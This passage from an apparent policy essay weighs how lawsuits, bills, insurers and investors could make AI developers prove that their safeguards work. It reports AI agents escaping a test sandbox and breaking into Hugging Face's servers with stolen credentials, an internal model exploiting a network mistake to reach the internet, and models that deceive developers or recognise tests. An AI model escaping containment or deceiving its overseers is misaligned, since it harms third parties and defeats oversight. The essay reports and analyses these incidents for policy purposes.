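or 1% of tests, and would be as dangerous as before. This does not mean that the training failed, only that the fall in the test score cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring cars on the road, and AI developers can likewise monitor models in ordinary use. New York's law takes a step toward this by requiring developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them outside a test. But monitoring finds problems only after release, and it misses any that the model successfully hides.

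A control argument offers protection earlier, because it does not depend on the model's good behavior. The developer assumes the model will try to cause harm, and has a test team or another model try as hard as it can to get past the safety measures. If the attempts fail, it matters much less whether the model would have behaved well. The evidence is convincing as long as the testers are at least as resourceful as the model. Once models become better than their testers at finding weaknesses, the developer will need another reason to trust the result, and nobody has found one that would satisfy a skeptical regulator.

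## Which pressures could make AI developers prove that their measures work

During a test by OpenAI in July 2026, about 700 of its AI agents broke into another company's computers. Lawsuits and bills in Congress followed, and AI developers themselves asked for regulation. Most of these efforts would make developers disclose more about their safety measures, but few would make them show that the measures work.

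### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped their *sandbox*, an environment built to keep them away from other computers, and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

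In August, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening limits on internet access, and adding monitoring. In September, an existing safety measure failed when one of the company's internal models exploited a network mistake and gained limited access to the internet, according to *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026). OpenAI may not have finished the improvements by then. It has since described using its strongest models to attack its own defenses. These attacks could produce good evidence of whether the defenses work, but no American regulator has the power to reject the results.

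OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and by 23 July members of the House had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another bill from the same day, the FRONTIER Act, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Its sponsors can hardly have written all this in two days, so it was probably another proposal prepared in advance, like the management rule that American offshore regulators had ready in 2010.

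The break-in may still change what the bill requires. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Congress similarly added safety review to the 1938 drug bill after the elixir deaths.

Containment is important because the break-in happened during a test, and a law that demanded proof only before a model's release would not have covered it. Drug law had a similar gap until 1962, which let Merrell hand out thalidomide as an experiment. A new law could close the gap for AI by making developers show that a sandbox can contain a dangerous model before they put the model in it.

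### What a lawsuit can bring into the open

The first official demands were for information. On 3 August, 15 states asked OpenAI for transparency about the break-in, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The states thought the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* explains.

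California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena in September and sued the company on 16 November. Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

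According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both numbers count the same kind of incident, the public knew about no more than a third of them. Investigators got this information with a subpoena, without needing a law that requires developers to prove their safety measures work.

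California makes two main claims. One is that OpenAI deceived the public about safety, which is a demand for honesty. It carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 80 incidents, the most it could impose would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

but if it counted a misleading statement to each of a million Californians, the limit would be $5 billion.

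The other claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a *public nuisance*, an interference with rights that the whole community shares. On this claim, Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. The judge would then have to decide how to tell whether the new safeguards worked. A court could in effect require a single company to prove that its safeguards work, though the judge would need expert help to assess the evidence.

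Florida's suit, from June, is more directly about testing. The Florida Attorney General (2026) accuses OpenAI of offering ChatGPT "without adequate safety testing" and of falsely claiming that it tests the product adequately. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so ignorance alone does not protect a company from the penalty. At least eight states had sued over ChatGPT by November, alleging among other things that it gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves.

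Florida's ten counts also include negligence, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports. In a negligence case, the person suing must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Evidence about safeguards comes out in stages:

1. The complaint names precautions that a careful developer would have taken.
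2. If the judge lets the case proceed, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath, a process called *discovery*. Lawyers can ask for test results, ignored warnings, and the reasons why nobody ran a particular test.
3. Expert witnesses tell the jury how well the safeguards worked and what better ones would have cost.

State lawsuits against tobacco companies made millions of pages of internal documents public in this way in the 1990s.

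In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a simple formula for reasonable care. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost is less than the expected harm it would prevent:

cost < reduction in probability × size of the loss

Suppose that a better containment system costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident by 2 percentage points. It prevents an expected loss of

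0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million

so the developer should install it. This is less strict than Britain's ALARP test, which may require a measure that costs more than it is worth. But both tests require somebody to estimate how much the measure reduces the risk, so a negligence case does ask about efficacy.

An AI lab could not fully defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that other labs have the same problem. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable because the boats lacked working radios, even though few tugs had them, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

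Lawsuits have serious limits as a source of proof. They usually start after the harm, and the person suing bears the burden of proof. Many cases settle before a jury hears the evidence, and judges can keep documents secret. It can also be hard to tell whether the model or the company that built a product with it was at fault. Discovery may even discourage testing, because plaintiffs can use a developer's records of the weaknesses it finds.

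A legislature could address this last problem by having courts presume that a developer was careless if it has no evidence that its safeguards worked. Developers would then benefit from testing. A House Democrat has at least proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Who would bear the burden under the new bills

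The most promising American proposal for requiring proof came from Senate negotiations between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), which reproduces a Reuters report, adds that the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test their products. The government could also block the release of some models, though developers could challenge this in federal court.

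The draft Senate bill would give an official the power to demand evidence and act on it, which no American AI law now does. But the secretary might never ask for evidence. "Reasonable steps" could also mean the steps that other developers take, whether or not anybody has shown that they work. When Stan (2026) described the draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks, so a weak federal law could prevent California from adopting stronger requirements.

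The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress to regulate it and its competitors. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's requests, which include common testing protocols, independent assessment, and written notice when a model gets round security controls. The strongest is for "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", which would require a developer to evaluate whether a model behaves as intended before releasing it. This would be close to premarket approval if the model had to pass and someone other than the developer set the pass mark. If the developer only had to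 run the evaluation, it could still release a model that did badly.

Anthropic's draft bill is more specific about the burden of proof, which it places on the government. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the draft, which Politico obtained in October. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. A developer could pay its evaluators if this did not compromise their independence. An evaluator that found a possible catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. To stop a release, the department would have to show a federal judge in Washington that the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to involve biological weapons,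 cyberattacks or loss of control.

Suppose evaluators attack a model's biological safeguards for a week and cannot tell whether the safeguards would withstand a month of attacks. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have too little evidence to stop the model's release. If a drug company had equally inconclusive evidence that its drug worked, the drug would stay off the market.

A good argument for involving a judge is that a government free to block models could use that power to punish companies it disliked or to favor their rivals. But Congress could keep judicial review and still put the burden of proof on developers, by requiring them to submit their evidence before release and letting them ask a judge to overturn a refusal.

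The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but would still need President Trump's signature. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. In September, Trump said the government already had adequate powers over technology companies. The administration's agreement with developers, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is voluntary and only "morally binding". *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that he does not mind "guardrails" if they do not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, November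 2026).

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The independent checks could become a requirement to prove that safety measures work if the checkers had to test those measures and governments acted on the results. Britain already does this for oil platforms.

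### Insurers are leaving

Insurers could demand evidence about safeguards before covering harm caused by AI, but many are excluding that harm instead. Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026), by Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS, describes the industry as retreating.

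A shared failure could be one reason. Suppose that an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use AI, and that each has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 claims a year

and will nearly always get between 70 and 130. But if all the companies use the same model, and a single fault in it would affect them all, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 10,000 at once. The average is still 100 a year, but the insurer needs a hundred times as much money in reserve to survive the bad year. A boiler insurer seldom had this problem, because one explosion did not set off the others.

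Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company has also promised some customers unlimited compensation for losses, and its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

At least two of the conditions for insurers to demand proof are therefore missing. Insurers cannot pay for the worst case and have little experience to help them price it. Lorica, who is generally skeptical of AI regulation, finds compulsory insurance interesting but is unsure how the market would work without historical data. Developers can also go without cover for catastrophes, as boiler owners once could.

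Allen proposes four policies to build an AI insurance market that speeds up the use of AI instead of slowing it. Such a market could produce useful evidence about frequent, moderate harms, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong prices, because insurers would soon see which safeguards reduced claims. It would probably help less with catastrophes. For those, governments could make insurance compulsory up to a limit and decide who pays beyond it, as they do for nuclear power. The limit would have to be high, or insurers would again have little reason to care whether a safeguard prevents the worst accidents.

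### What investors can demand

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On the first day the market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press (November 2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. If investors discovered that it had overstated its safety and the shares fell by 10%, they would lose

$1.75 trillion × 0.1 = $175 billion

which is 175,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation of its AI law. The company would not have to pay that amount itself, but shareholders would have a strong reason to sue.

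Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration document contained an important false statement, without having to prove that the company knew it was false. The directors and the banks that handled the sale can usually escape liability only by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. If an AI developer states in that document that a filter stops nearly all dangerous requests, its banks therefore have reason to ask for the evidence.

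But a company can protect itself by claiming less. A warning that "our safety measures may fail" is true whether the measures are excellent or useless. Anthropic even warned investors in its filing about the danger AI could pose to humanity. Such warnings are honest and useful, but investors can't learn from them how well any safeguard works. Judges also tend to dismiss legal claims over vague statements, such as a general commitment to safety, because no sensible investor would rely on such statements.

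Boeing's experience after the 737 MAX crashes is a good guide to what a publicly traded AI developer risks. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. Its directors had already settled a shareholder lawsuit for $237.5 million. The judge had allowed that lawsuit to proceed because the shareholders plausibly alleged that the board had no proper system for overseeing safety. These cases give directors a reason to ask for evidence that safety measures work, but both came after two crashes, and the money went to investors or the company.

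Investors may also discourage developers from proving that their measures work. AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September, after the leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development. The danger may have alarmed investors, but a slowdown would also cut the profits they hoped for. If they fear delay more than accidents, they will reward a developer for skipping a test.

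The Securities and Exchange Commission could turn investor pressure into a demand for proof by requiring developers to report how their main safeguards performed in tests, using a common method, and to have auditors check the figures. Investors, who now mostly have to rely on developers' promises, could then use these figures to compare companies, as they do with financial accounts.

### The six conditions applied to AI

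The historical cases suggested six conditions that might help shift the burden of proof. The ratings below are for the United States in December 2026 and, like the historical ratings, are judgments.

| Condition | Met for AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visible deaths or injuries | Partly | States link ChatGPT to deaths, but the Hugging Face break-in killed nobody |
| Proposal for proof already drafted | Partly | The Senate draft would let an official request proof, but it has stalled |
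| Body competent to judge | Partly | The Commerce Department has AI safety researchers, but would need many more |
| Usable test method | Partly | Testers can attack safeguards and run trials, but rare harms and models that recognize tests remain difficult |
| Power to keep product off the market | No | The government has no general power to require approval of a model before release |
| Firms that gain from proof | Partly | OpenAI and Anthropic want national rules, and evaluators would get more work |

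The European Union has more power, since the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model. But in the past, regulators often gained this power through the same reform that required proof, so the gap in American law need not prevent a similar reform for AI.

The deaths that states attribute to ChatGPT may have less political effect than a single disaster that killed as many people, because they happened separately and people can dispute what caused each one. They also involve how a chatbot talks to vulnerable people, so a law that responded to them might require good evidence about suicide safeguards but none about safeguards against cyberattacks or weapons.

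The Hugging Face incident is closer to Three Mile Island, since both were alarming failures that did little visible harm. Nuclear operators responded by inspecting one another, while OpenAI's main political response was to ask Congress for rules. AI developers may feel less dependent on one another's conduct than nuclear operators did, because a rival's accident could also bring them customers.

Proposals already drafted when an AI disaster happens may matter most. Regulators adopted the ready-made management rule after Deepwater Horizon, and lawmakers could similarly turn to the FRONTIER Act, with its frameworks and audits, after an AI disaster. They could pass it quickly and tell voters that they had acted. Anyone who wants developers to prove that their measures work would do well to have a bill ready that clearly puts the burden of proof on developers.

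### The case against requiring proof

The cheapest part of a proof requirement is often the test itself. Suppose that a trial of AI safeguards with 1,700 people costs $10,000 per person:

1,700 × $10,000 = $17 million

That is about 3.4% of a year's revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 0.03% for one that earns $50 billion. A fixed cost gives the largest companies an advantage, which may be one reason they ask for regulation. Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The FRONTIER Act varies its requirements with the size of the developer to reduce this advantage. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so it would be better to lower the cost for small companies, for example with publicly funded tests, than to exempt them.

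Delay is a stronger objection. If a new model helps doctors or scientists, patients lose something for every month it waits, as they did when the FDA was slow to approve good drugs. Suppose that a three-month delay costs the public $3 billion, and that the requirement makes a $100 billion catastrophe less likely. The benefit exceeds the cost if the requirement cuts the chance of that catastrophe by more than

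$3 billion ÷ $100 billion = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. Nobody knows the true figure for any model, and people who disagree about proof often disagree mainly about this. The calculation does suggest that long delays make sense only for models that could do enormous harm. Even Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, regards short delays for safety tests as a reasonable compromise.

Foreign competition makes delay more costly. Thune wants guardrails that do not harm America's ability to stay ahead, and Stanciuc writes that the European Union has agreed to thin out rules much like those OpenAI requested. How much ground a developer would lose depends on whether it can start its next model while testing the last. If it can, a three-month test makes every release three months late. If each model has to wait until the previous one passes, the delays add up, and after four models the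 developer is

4 × 3 = 12 months

behind. A legislature could limit the damage by letting training continue during most tests, though that would be risky for a model that might escape. It could also require the same proof for foreign models sold in its market, much as Europe requires American aircraft to meet European rules. This would not stop people from downloading a foreign model whose weights are already public. An international agreement such as the Manchester Compact could help with that, but only if China joined and governments could check that developers complied.

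The most serious objection is that the tests are not good enough yet. If Congress wrote today's tests into law, developers might train their models to pass them, and officials might approve a dangerous model with more confidence than it deserved. The Nimrod's safety case created the same kind of false confidence. A law could also require something nobody can define. Lorica points out that a ban on self-improving AI would need a definition of self-improvement, and asks whether using a coding agent to improve the training process would count.

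These are good reasons to avoid fixing particular tests in a statute, but weaker reasons to require no evidence at all. Congress could set a general standard and leave a regulator to work out the details, as it did with drugs. Some AI safety measures are much easier to test than others. To test a sandbox, a developer can have skilled people and other models try to break out of it. An escape would show that the sandbox needs work, though failed attempts wouldn't prove that nothing will ever escape. A law could start by requiring evidence for measures like this one and extend the requirement to others as tests improve.

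Somebody still has to judge the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's most important outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. Lorica agrees that developers should not evaluate their own work, but expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough experts. Private evaluators could do it instead, but he worries that they would behave like the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis while taking fees from the banks that sold them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, with independent standards and long experience of how products fail. That is a better model, but Underwriters Laboratories had listed the Omega sprinkler heads, so evaluators would have to keep testing safeguards after approving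 them, and a regulator would need the power to act when safeguards failed.
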